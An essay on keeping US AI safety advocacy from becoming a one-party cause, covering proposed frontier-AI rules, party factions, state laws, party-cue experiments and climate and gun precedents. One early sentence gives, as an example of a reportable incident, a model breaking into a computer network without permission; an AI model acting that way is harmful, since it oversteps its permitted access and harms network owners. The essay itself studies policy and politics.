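# Keeping AI safety advocacy from becoming associated with one political party

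## What AI safety advocates ask for and where the US parties stand

AI safety advocacy is the organised effort to persuade governments and the public to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Advocates worry mainly that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, or will use them to make mass-casualty weapons. Their proposals would mostly affect a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. In the United States, binding rules on these companies generally have to come from Congress or a state legislature. Because these bodies are organised by party, advocates have a practical reason to keep either party from seeing AI safety as the other's cause.

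### From incident reports to a ban

The least demanding requests are for information. Advocates want developers to publish how they manage dangerous capabilities and to tell the government when something goes wrong, such as a model breaking into a computer network without permission. Many also want outsiders to check the companies' work. Nat Purser directs US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits for every frontier developer. Purser said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that audits are needed because people find models harder to oversee as they become more powerful. Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Tegmark said in WLRN's *DeSantis heightens push for AI rules as bill falters*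 (2026) that nobody in Tallahassee may sell a sandwich until an inspector has seen the kitchen, and that AI is the only industry without that sort of check.

Some bills go further and would give officials the power to stop a company. The Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in June 2026 with the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would also require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. Hindustan Times reported that the bill's threshold for "catastrophic" is more than 50 deaths or at least $1bn of damage. A bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu would require companies to keep a "kill switch", a technical means of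 shutting down their systems, and would let the homeland security secretary order its use after certain catastrophes.

Some advocates want AI development to stop now. In early December 2026, a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, for a halt to all frontier development. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Democratic representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence, along with a pause on advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

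Libertarians object most to giving the government the power to shut down a model. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues that a government with this power could also punish a company whose model produces content it dislikes. Cato would accept a narrow rule with an objective threshold, and would require officials to defend any shutdown before a judge. Some advocates are willing to compromise on this power. Brad Carson, co-founder of Public First Action, an Anthropic-backed group that campaigns for regulation, told Hindustan Times that a bipartisan bill may need concessions on how easily the government can shut a model down. He said the other likely concession is on the bill's scope, including whether it should cover only existential risks or also legal liability and children's use of chatbots.

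### The neighbouring disputes

That question of breadth comes up because American politicians are arguing about many AI issues at once, mostly over harms that people can already see. These arguments also divide the parties in different ways.

Members of both parties support restricting children's access to chatbots. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, a libertarian magazine's overview that is hostile to such regulation, lists eight Democratic and four Republican co-sponsors for the Republican senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, which would keep AI companions away from minors. Hawley also has Democratic partners on a bill that would make listed companies report quarterly how many workers they fire or hire because of AI. Voters are angry about the electricity bills and land use associated with data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. On 9 November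 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among many other things, protect electricity customers from paying to supply data centres with power.

Agreement between the parties looks harder to reach on bias. Texas legislators started in December 2024 with a broad draft against discrimination by AI systems, similar to Colorado's law. They limited the private-sector duties to intentional acts after President Trump's January 2025 order against burdensome AI rules, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025). Under the final text, unequal outcomes alone do not prove discrimination.

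A politician can therefore be active on AI without addressing what safety advocates care about most. For example, AP's summary of the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 said it asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans about the technology. That list does not include loss of control. Polls can also combine separate concerns. One exit poll in November reported a single result for "AI and data centers", so we can't tell how many voters were thinking of catastrophe rather than their electricity bills.

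### From 2023 to December 2026

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of their most powerful models for six months. That October President Biden, a Democrat, ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict state safety bill in September 2024. President Trump, a Republican, took office in January 2025, repealed Biden's order and made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. Republicans in Congress then tried to freeze state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strike the freeze from a budget bill. Newsom signed a narrower safety law that September. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed another in December, the same month Trump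 ordered the Justice Department to review "onerous" state laws. The White House framework followed in March 2026 and the FRONTIER Act in June. In September, Sanders and Casar introduced their ban, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned on television that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade, and the heads of leading laboratories called for a slower pace. Trump dismissed the alarm in a series of posts, then signed a voluntary accord with the companies. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by the end of the month senators were unsure whether they would even introduce a joint bill before the election. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Later that month House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported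 that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte.

### How a bill becomes law, and who controls each step

A federal bill must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate in the same wording before going to the president, who can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The House passes bills by simple majority. In the Senate, most bills stall unless 60 of the 100 members vote to end debate, so a minority of 41 can block them through the filibuster. Budget bills can avoid the filibuster, as Mesa explained in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* (2026), but strict limits on their contents leave little room for AI safety standards.

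Republicans control both chambers until the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats, counting the independents who sit with them, and at least 260 of the 435 House seats. According to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*, two Louisiana seats will be decided in runoffs on 12 December, with Republicans favoured in both. If every member votes, the arithmetic is as follows.

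| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Democrats could abolish the filibuster with 51 votes of their own. They can spare five senators, and at least four have publicly opposed outright abolition, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026). Abolishing it would help them little, because Trump keeps the veto until January 2029. Before the election Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto", then added, in an interview quoted in NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), that "at some point we'll probably make deals". So for two years a federal AI safety law needs either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto,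 and nothing in the current record suggests that enough of them would defect.

Observers disagree about the odds of a federal deal on AI. In September, Basu wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026) that consensus on federal regulation was almost unimaginable, probably until early 2029, whichever party won Congress. In December, Purser saw "real dealmaking potential", citing growing public attention and the pressure state laws are putting on Washington. Both could be right if the deal is small.

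### Republicans and the wider right

The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* divides conservatives into sceptics, techno-optimists and a large, persuadable middle. The sceptics come mostly from the religious and populist right. They fear for workers, children and local communities, and they do not want a few technology companies to hold so much power, which Steve Bannon, the populist broadcaster and former Trump strategist, calls "technofeudalism". Hawley is the most prominent sceptic in Congress. Bannon and the governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah share many of these worries. Many sceptics draw on Christian social thought. Brad Littlejohn, who advises the socially conservative Alliance for a Better Future, compares AI to a runaway train whose builders cannot say where it is going.

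This group is an obvious potential ally for safety advocates, though their aims only partly match. Sceptics' bills more often limit chatbots or data centres than frontier research. Hawley, the main exception, has proposed with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that developers submit their models to the government for testing before release. Hindustan Times judged their bill the toughest of those before Congress in September, apparently not counting the Sanders and Casar ban.

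The supporters of fast development include Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, the investor Marc Andreessen, and Dean Ball, who left the administration and now works at OpenAI. They expect AI to bring cures for disease and rapid economic growth, and they believe the United States is in a race with China that it could lose by holding back. In response to the laboratories' own warnings, Sacks argues that companies that think frontier AI is moving too fast can slow down without asking Washington to restrain their competitors. This camp has the fewest people, but it has money and influence with Trump, who has governed largely as it would wish.

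Most elected Republicans belong to the middle. They favour business and dislike regulation, but they are open to complaints about technology. The American Conservative places Senator Ted Cruz of Texas in this group. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, warned in September against rules that Congress does not yet understand and proposed a summit with the AI labs instead. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them.

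National-security conservatives don't fit neatly into these divisions. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records in November showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers. The export controls that such members want would restrict who can build powerful AI, which is why some safety advocates welcome them. The motives differ, however, because a legislator who wants China to have fewer chips may also want American companies to develop AI faster.

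### Democrats and the wider left

Democrats have not agreed on a programme either. Those who speak most openly of catastrophe include Casar, Ro Khanna, Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan and Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats. All four want some form of ban or moratorium. Others take the same danger seriously but propose more conventional regulation. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and enters the House in January, proposes independently verified safety standards, fines and protection for whistleblowers.

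Democrats have done more work on present harms. Senator Dick Durbin's DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue over sexual deepfakes, passed the Senate without objection in January 2026, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is championing it in the House. Representative Greg Landsman wants data centres to pay the full cost of the energy they use. Concern about these harms need not compete with concern about catastrophe, and the same people often have both. Klobuchar, for example, campaigned against deepfakes before negotiating with Thune.

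The best-known proponents of the view that AI is overhyped are outside Congress. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued that talk of all-powerful machines serves the companies selling the products and distracts from the damage those products already do. The claim that AI's capabilities are weak has become harder to defend now that frontier models solve complex, multistep problems on their own. The suspicion about companies' motives remains more plausible, and some on the right share it. Basu found Trump's allies in venture capital calling the safety alarms a ploy by dominant firms to obtain favourable rules.

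The Democratic Party also has a business-friendly wing. In September, Barack Obama, Kamala Harris and Nancy Pelosi endorsed Project Blueprint, which aims to repair relations between Democrats and the technology industry while promoting what Harris called "sensible" oversight. Its main funder, Ron Conway, has also supported Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections but cannot give to candidates) that has worked to weaken state AI laws.

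### What the states did

Because Congress has passed no general frontier safety law, the states have set the rules, and the party pattern is clearer at that level. Democratic governors signed the California and New York laws. The California law requires companies to report safety incidents within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1m. The New York law required faster disclosure.

None of the three most active Republican-led states has an equivalent law. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott signed an AI bill in June 2025 sponsored by a fellow Republican, Giovanni Capriglione. The law forbids building or deploying AI with the intention of inciting self-harm, violence or crime, and it gives companies a 36-month programme for testing products under legal protection. It does not require frontier developers to report incidents or submit to audits. In his signing message, printed with the Texas Legislature's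 *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), Abbott told state agencies to protect federal funding if Congress later barred states from enforcing AI rules.

Utah came closer to the Californian model. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who once worked at Google, wrote a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. It cleared a House committee without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so Republican voters do not seem to have minded Fiefia's stand, although many things besides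 AI affect a primary.

In Florida, Republicans disagreed among themselves. DeSantis appeared with Tegmark in March 2026 and said there had to be "a way to pull the plug", but his "AI Bill of Rights" dealt mainly with chatbots, parental control and the use of people's likenesses. The state Senate passed it 35 to 2 in March and 37 to 1 in April, but the House refused to take it up both times. The Trump administration had contacted the House speaker, Daniel Perez, to discourage it, according to WLRN's *Florida’s ‘AI Bill of Rights’* (2026). "He is not wrong for wanting that," Perez said of DeSantis's wish to protect children, in CBS News' *Florida House again rejects Gov. Ron DeSantis' AI, vaccine measures*, but Perez thought AI was a matter of national security for Washington to settle. His designated successor, Sam Garrison, also hoped Washington would settle it, and has since said that Florida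 may have to act if Washington does not.

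## How an issue becomes attached to one party

Republicans in Utah and Florida could disagree openly about AI in 2026 partly because their party had no settled position on it. Many issues begin this way, followed only by specialists and a few officials, while most voters have no opinion. Then a prominent politician takes a side, and news reports start to mention the politician along with the issue. Voters who know little about the substance use the politician's name as a shortcut, which political scientists call a party cue. Some adopt their own leader's view, while others turn against whatever the opposing leader supports. Once enough voters have moved, an elected official who disagrees with them risks losing the next primary, the election in which a party's voters choose their candidate. Officials therefore adopt their voters' position, which makes the party look more united and strengthens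 the cue.

Ordinary Republicans quickly changed their minds about wage and price controls after President Nixon unexpectedly introduced them in 1971. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) takes this example from the political scientist John Zaller. Zaller thought that leaders had the most influence on unfamiliar issues, where people have too little information to form their own view.

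### How far voters follow a party

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed strongly partisan students a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare proposal. He wrote two versions of the proposal. The generous version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added full medical insurance, job training and college tuition. The harsh version paid $250 a month, offered only partial medical insurance, and stopped for good after 18 months. No real programme was as generous as the first or as harsh as the second. Cohen also varied which party supported the proposal. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported it, and the other half read the reverse. The students then rated their own support from 1 to 7, with these average results.

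| Proposal | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, backed by Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh, backed by Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, backed by Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, backed by Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

In an experiment by Cohen, liberal students preferred a harsh welfare programme with Democratic support to a generous one with Republican support, and conservative students did the opposite. The students could tell the proposals apart. In a second experiment, liberals who saw no party positions preferred the generous proposal by 4.75 to 3.31. When Cohen presented the generous proposal as backed by Republicans and the harsh one as backed by Democrats, liberals preferred the harsh one by 5.00 to 3.20. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare followed their party as much as the others did.

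Laziness does not seem to explain this. In a third experiment, conservatives read both proposals side by side, and their preferences flipped in the same way. Those who saw the party positions said they read just as carefully as those who did not, and they remembered about as many details. People also did not notice that the party positions had influenced them. Students in the first experiment rated the influence of the proposal's details on their opinion at 5.71 out of 7, and the influence of the typical Democrat's or Republican's beliefs at only 3.25.

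The experiments were small, with 72 usable participants in the first and 28 in the third. Cohen picked students with strong party loyalties and strong feelings about welfare, described the parties as almost unanimous, and added partisan quotations. He ran a further test without the quotations on 29 liberals, and news that Democrats opposed the generous proposal still lowered support for it, from 5.20 to 4.07. So the effect looks real, but its size among ordinary voters could be quite different.

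Barber and Pope's *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019) tested this on a broader sample, using Donald Trump because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues during his first presidential campaign. The study could therefore truthfully attribute either position to him. It surveyed 1,300 Americans, according to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, a summary from the researchers' university. Before giving their own opinion, some respondents read that Trump supported a liberal policy, such as a minimum wage above $10 an hour. Others read a conservative Trump position, and a control group read nothing about him. Many people moved towards whichever position they had seen. The effect was greatest among strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew less about politics, and self-described conservatives, who became more willing to support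 even a liberal policy when told that Trump supported it.

Political scientist Stephen Nicholson had found something different during the 2008 election. He asked people about immigration reform and housing foreclosures, issues on which Barack Obama and John McCain had taken the same position. Some respondents read that Obama supported the policy, some that McCain did, and some saw no name. *Polarizing Cues* (2014), in the American Journal of Political Science, reports that neither candidate won over his own party's supporters. But McCain's support made Democrats more likely to oppose a policy, and Obama's had the same effect on Republicans. The original research article, also called *Polarizing Cues*, adds that President Bush's endorsement repelled Democrats without persuading Republicans, and that politicians' names drove people apart more than party labels did.

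The two results conflict on whether a leader can persuade his own side. The most likely reason is that the leaders were different. Many conservatives distrusted McCain in 2008, and Bush was unpopular by the end of his presidency, whereas Republican voters were unusually loyal to Trump. If so, advocates can expect a statement from Trump, for or against AI safety measures, to matter much more than one from an ordinary senator. A leader's ability to turn the other party's voters against a position seems to depend less on personal loyalty.

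Researchers also disagree about whether voters ignore a policy's content once they know where the parties stand. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock argued that voters still consider the content. In his two experiments, people read about proposed changes to health care for the poor. When they had real information about the policy, it affected their opinions at least as much as the parties' positions did, and knowing those positions did not stop them from thinking about the policy. Bullock thought parties seem so powerful in ordinary life because people rarely know even a little about what a bill would do.

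Adam Berinsky's 2009 experiment on whether the United States should defend South Korea found that parties had a larger influence. Among 4,019 adults, support for intervention was 12% to 22% higher when both parties favoured it than when both opposed it. Changing the reasons for the war and the likely casualties moved support by only 5% to 12%. Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, later got results closer to Bullock's. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), they found that clear information about a policy made people less likely to let party cues determine their opinions. Encouraging people to think harder about politics made no measurable difference, which is consistent with Cohen's finding that his students thought hard and still followed their party.

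The experiments varied the issue, the leader and the amount of information at the same time, so I would not combine them into one estimate, but they do suggest when party cues are strong. Cohen expected party positions to have little effect where people already know what an issue means to them morally, as with abortion, and a large effect where the merits are ambiguous. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* (2023) cites work by Agadjanian showing that conflicting messages from the same party weaken its cue. Frontier AI policy is technical and unfamiliar, so voters have little besides party cues to judge it by, but for now Republicans are hearing conflicting messages from Hawley and DeSantis on one side and Sacks on the other.

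Evidence from Finland partly addresses the objection that all these people were answering hypothetical questions with nothing at stake. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa studied two actual reforms there and found that voters' views on welfare shifted in response to measures their own parties had introduced. Finland has many parties and coalition governments, so the result is better evidence of voters following their own side than of voters in a two-party system rejecting what the other side supports.

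### Which party ends up on which side

Macy and colleagues tested whether the side a party takes on an issue depends on who happens to speak first rather than on the party's principles. They asked 2,271 Democrats and Republicans about 20 unfamiliar issues that might become controversial, including robot lawyers and the use of genetic information. They divided the participants at random into ten "worlds". In two, people answered without knowing what anyone else thought. In the other eight, each person could see which party had been more likely to agree so far in that world, and each new answer updated the display for the next person.

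The parties were much further apart when participants could see the other answers. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans was roughly 10 percentage points in the worlds without this information. In the worlds with it, the gap was 29 points among people who identified strongly with a party and 21 points among the rest. But for 13 of the 20 statements, which party was more supportive varied between worlds. For example, Democrats favoured a statement about genetic information and Republicans opposed it in two worlds, while the reverse was true in two others.

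The first few people to answer strongly influenced the outcome. Macy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between the party gap among the first ten people and the gap among everyone who came later (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). The gap in the worlds without influence, which shows how much each party liked the idea on its own merits, had a correlation of only 0.18 with the gap among later people.

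The researchers made influence as visible as they could, with red and blue text and a question that began "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican". They also chose issues on which people had few existing opinions. Real controversies involve lobbyists, donors and news coverage, which might reverse an alignment that began by chance or might entrench it. I think the experiment shows that chance can decide which party takes which side on a new issue, but not that it usually does.

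Views on AI regulation probably differed by party from the start. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican local officials were already less supportive than Democratic ones of government regulation of AI in general, of rules to make sure deployed systems are safe, robust and fair, and of bias audits for hiring software. The Republican officials were probably applying a general view of regulation to a new subject. We cannot tell from their answers whether they thought AI was less dangerous.

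A policy can become partisan without a politician's endorsement, because voters also notice whom it would help. PsyPost's *How a single detail about Trump radically changes partisan views on immigration* describes an experiment in which some Americans read that migrants tended to support Trump. Without that detail, Democrats' average support for more immigration was 5.3 on a 10-point scale and Republicans' was 3.0. With it, Democrats averaged 4.4 and Republicans 4.3. One detail about who benefits almost removed the difference, even on one of the most familiar and divisive issues in American politics. By analogy, voters who come to believe that AI safety laws would mainly help one party's donors might judge the laws on that basis. None of the experiments above tested a party cue on frontier AI safety, so applying them to it is an inference.

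### Doubting the problem because of the remedy

People can also divide over a danger without hearing from any politician, if they dislike the proposed way of reducing it. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this "solution aversion" in a 2014 article of that name. In one of their experiments, participants read a scientific statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit during the century. They also read about a remedy, which was either government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, or the free market, such as innovation in green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation believed temperatures would rise by at least as much as the statement predicted, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. The remedy made no difference among Democrats.

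Liberals did something similar when Campbell and Kay asked people about violent home break-ins. Supporters of gun control played down how common these were when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

One explanation for this is wishful thinking. A more charitable one is that people reasonably distrust a warning when it comes with a policy they think the speaker already wanted. A libertarian who hears that AI might kill everyone, and then that Washington needs a licensing agency, may suspect that the speaker wanted the agency before worrying about AI. The experiments do not clearly separate the two explanations, but the result for an advocate is much the same either way. More evidence about AI risk may not resolve a voter's doubts about it if those doubts are really about the proposed policy.

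### Climate change

Climate change, the case AI safety advocates most often want to avoid repeating, did not start out as a Democratic issue. In August 1988 George H. W. Bush, then the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Democrats were wary of the costs too, and in July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. That year Gallup found that about half of each party's supporters thought the effects of global warming had already begun, with a gap of around four points between the parties.

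In the fall of 1997, President Clinton and Vice President Gore campaigned for what became the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser surveyed Americans before and after the campaign, and reported in *The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate About Global Warming on American Public Opinion* (2000) that opinion overall hardly changed. But the gap between the shares of strong Democrats and strong Republicans who believed in warming grew from about 5 percentage points to about 18, almost entirely because Democrats became more convinced, with little change yet among Republicans.

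Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, six years after he lost a presidential election. Some senior Republicans still supported action on climate change. McCain ran for president in 2008 on a plan to cap emissions and let companies trade permits, and Newt Gingrich, a former Republican speaker of the House, made a television advert with the Democratic speaker, Nancy Pelosi. But Republican voters were already moving away from that position. By 2008 the gap between the parties in Gallup's polling had reached about 34 points, with roughly three-quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans saying that warming had begun. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Republicans who said there was solid evidence that the earth was warming fell from 62% in January 2007 to 35% in October 2009. The share of Democrats also fell, from 86% to 75%, so something besides party was involved,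 perhaps the recession.

Republican politicians then followed. In June 2009 a bill to cap emissions passed the House by 219 to 212, with eight Republican votes, but died in the Senate. A year later Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who accepted the science and had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary by about 71% to 29%. He had also annoyed conservatives on other matters, including the bank bailout. Gingrich later disowned the advert.

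One explanation is that industry paid to spread doubt about climate science. Between 1989 and 2002 the Global Climate Coalition, whose members included oil, coal and car companies, lobbied against limits on emissions and emphasised the uncertainties in the science. In *Corporate Funding and Ideological Polarization about Climate Change* (2016), Justin Farrell analysed more than 40,000 texts that 164 sceptical organisations produced between 1993 and 2013. He found that organisations with corporate funding were more likely to have written and spread material that polarised the issue.

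Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula think this explanation is insufficient. In *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018), they examined over 8,000 newspaper and television stories. Coverage became more partisan over time, but the most notable trend was the growing presence of Democratic politicians. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), they compared coverage with opinion polls over time and linked messages from Democrats to later scepticism among Republicans. A survey experiment supported the same conclusion. They argue that Republicans learned that climate change was a Democratic cause mainly by hearing Democrats talk about it.

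The opinion figures allow a rough test. If manufactured doubt alone had caused most of the change in opinion, we might expect both parties to have become less sure, but Democrats became much more sure between 1997 and 2008. Defenders of the industry explanation can fairly reply that the sceptical groups were writing for conservatives, the people most likely to read and trust them. This makes the two explanations hard to separate using polls alone. Timing doesn't settle the matter either, because Democrats are in the news about climate change when they are proposing climate laws. Republicans may have been reacting against the laws (which would be solution aversion) rather than against the Democrats.

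I think recoil better explains when Republican voters moved, and industry money better explains why so few Republican leaders tried to bring them back. Americans for Prosperity, a group founded by the oil and chemicals billionaires Charles and David Koch, persuaded many Republican members of Congress to sign a pledge against climate taxes. After Inglis's defeat, a Republican who wanted to give voters a different cue could expect well-funded opposition. Much of that pressure would not show up in news stories, because donations and pledges influence politicians directly.

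If industry-funded doubt is the main danger, advocates should focus on rebutting it and publicising the evidence. But a publicity campaign fronted by well-known Democrats could lose more Republicans than it wins over if the main danger is recoil, even if everything in the campaign is true.

### Gun control

Members of an interest group, the National Rifle Association, pushed the gun issue toward one party. For much of the twentieth century the group was best known for marksmanship, hunting and conservation, and officials treated gun laws mainly as crime prevention. At its 1977 convention in Cincinnati, activists replaced the leadership and committed the organisation to defending the right to own guns. In 1980 it made its first presidential endorsement, of the Republican Ronald Reagan.

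Congress took decades to divide by party on gun control. In May 1994, 38 House Republicans voted for a ban on assault weapons and 77 Democrats voted against it. When the House passed another ban in 2022, two Republicans voted for it and five Democrats voted against. Voters in both parties still broadly support some narrower rules, such as keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders. Part of the change was in what people took an opinion on guns to mean. In 1970 a hunter could favour a particular gun law on practical grounds, but by 2000 the same opinion sounded like a statement of which side the hunter was on.

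### How AI differs from climate change

The remedies for climate change would have raised petrol and electricity prices for nearly everyone and threatened jobs in particular states, many of which elect Republicans. Most proposals on frontier AI would put duties on a few large companies that neither party's voters especially like, so solution aversion should be weaker, at least for modest bills. A halt to all frontier development could provoke more of it, since conservatives worried about China and libertarians worried about state power both have reasons to dislike a halt.

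AI companies are also more divided than the oil industry was in the 1990s. Anthropic and Ron Conway have funded opposite sides of the argument over regulation, and the heads of leading laboratories have asked for a slower pace. It is hard for an industry to manufacture doubt about a danger when some of its own leaders are warning of it, although their involvement also adds to the suspicion that they want rules to suit themselves.

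Republican voters hear warnings about AI from people they have reason to trust, including Bannon and DeSantis. Fiefia's primary victory in Utah suggests that a Republican could still support a frontier safety law in 2026 without losing the primary as Inglis did. Trump has sent mixed signals, mocking the alarm in September and then signing a voluntary accord with the companies. Barber and Pope's results suggest that if he settled on one position, many strong Republicans would adopt it, whatever they had thought before.

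In other ways AI safety is more vulnerable than climate change to becoming partisan. The parties divided over climate change even though scientists had a century of thermometer readings. Nobody can measure the risk of losing control of AI so directly, and the catastrophe that advocates most fear has not happened. Cohen's account implies that party cues have more influence when the evidence is this ambiguous. AI politics also moves faster. Two decades passed between Bush's speech and the collapse in Republican belief, whereas AI safety went from an open letter to presidential posts in three and a half years. From January 2027 Democrats will control both chambers of Congress and decide which AI bills get a vote, so Republican voters may soon hear about frontier safety mostly from Democratic leaders, much as they heard about climate change in 2009.

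## What losing one party costs, and the case for a partisan campaign

Advocates have to decide how hard to work to stop AI safety from becoming a Democratic cause. Keeping both parties involved usually means accepting weaker bills and slower negotiations. It can also mean keeping a distance from enthusiastic supporters with close ties to one party. Some advocates think this gives up too much, and that a popular cause does better when partisans fight for it.

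### The fourth Republican

Greene (2026) explains in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* that from January, Senate Democrats can approve nominees and pass budget measures alone. Most other bills will need at least four Republicans. Shutt and Figueroa report in *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader* that Chuck Schumer is ready to use the budget route if Republicans refuse to cooperate. Advocates might get money for government testing of AI models through a budget measure, but probably not compulsory audits. Trump could veto either, and he expects to start bargaining after a month or so.

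Most major laws have passed with support from both parties. James Curry and Frances Lee found in *Nonparty Government* that the coalitions behind recent laws, including landmark ones, were nearly as bipartisan as those of the 1970s. When a majority party passed one of its priorities, most of the minority party's members in at least one chamber usually voted for it. According to Maryland Today, few significant laws passed on party-line votes, as the 2010 Affordable Care Act and the 2017 tax cuts did. These findings don't prove that courting the other party helps bills pass, since uncontroversial bills attract both parties anyway.

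The New Republic's *Why I’m Nervous as Hell*, a left-wing opinion piece, argues that seeking Republican votes is futile. Three Republicans might help Democrats end debate on a bill, it says, but the fourth would face a well-funded primary challenger for supplying the 60th vote. The piece is about health subsidies, Medicaid and the minimum wage, which the parties have fought over for decades. On AI, Hawley already sponsors bills with Democrats, and Thune has negotiated with Klobuchar. Four Republican votes are therefore conceivable if AI safety isn't tied to one party, but the fourth would be much harder to get if Republican primary voters saw a vote for AI safety as a vote for the Democrats.

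### The repeal of Biden's AI order

President Biden's October 2023 order shows how quickly a new president can undo a measure that is associated with one party. The order required large laboratories to report to the government and, according to Lawfare, directed federal agencies to guard against risks in their own use of AI. Trump soon promised to scrap it. The Republican platform of July 2024 called the order "dangerous" and said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology (Fortune, 2024).

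Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with 77 other Biden actions. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it between an order on COVID-19 vaccination requirements and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening section attacks diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and does not mention AI. Republicans had specific complaints about the AI order, but by then it was also part of a large package of Biden's actions.

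In *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that Biden "quickly politicized this issue" by acting without Congress, and derailed growing bipartisan momentum for a law. Biden's defenders can answer that Congress had not passed a law and might never have done so, and there is no way to test which side is right.

The episode is weaker evidence about laws than advocates sometimes suggest. A president can revoke any executive order alone, whereas repealing a law takes votes in both chambers of Congress. The Biden administration also never finalized the reporting rules it had proposed for frontier developers, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

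Two days after the revocation, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that one part of Biden's programme was still in place: the AI Safety Institute, a government body focused on national security. The Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MRC Free Speech America's *Initiative #7* (2025), from a conservative group that counts the Biden order among 57 "censorship initiatives", complained that the administration had rebranded the institute instead of dismantling it. The institute may have survived because Republicans share its focus on national security.

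### How long one-party laws last

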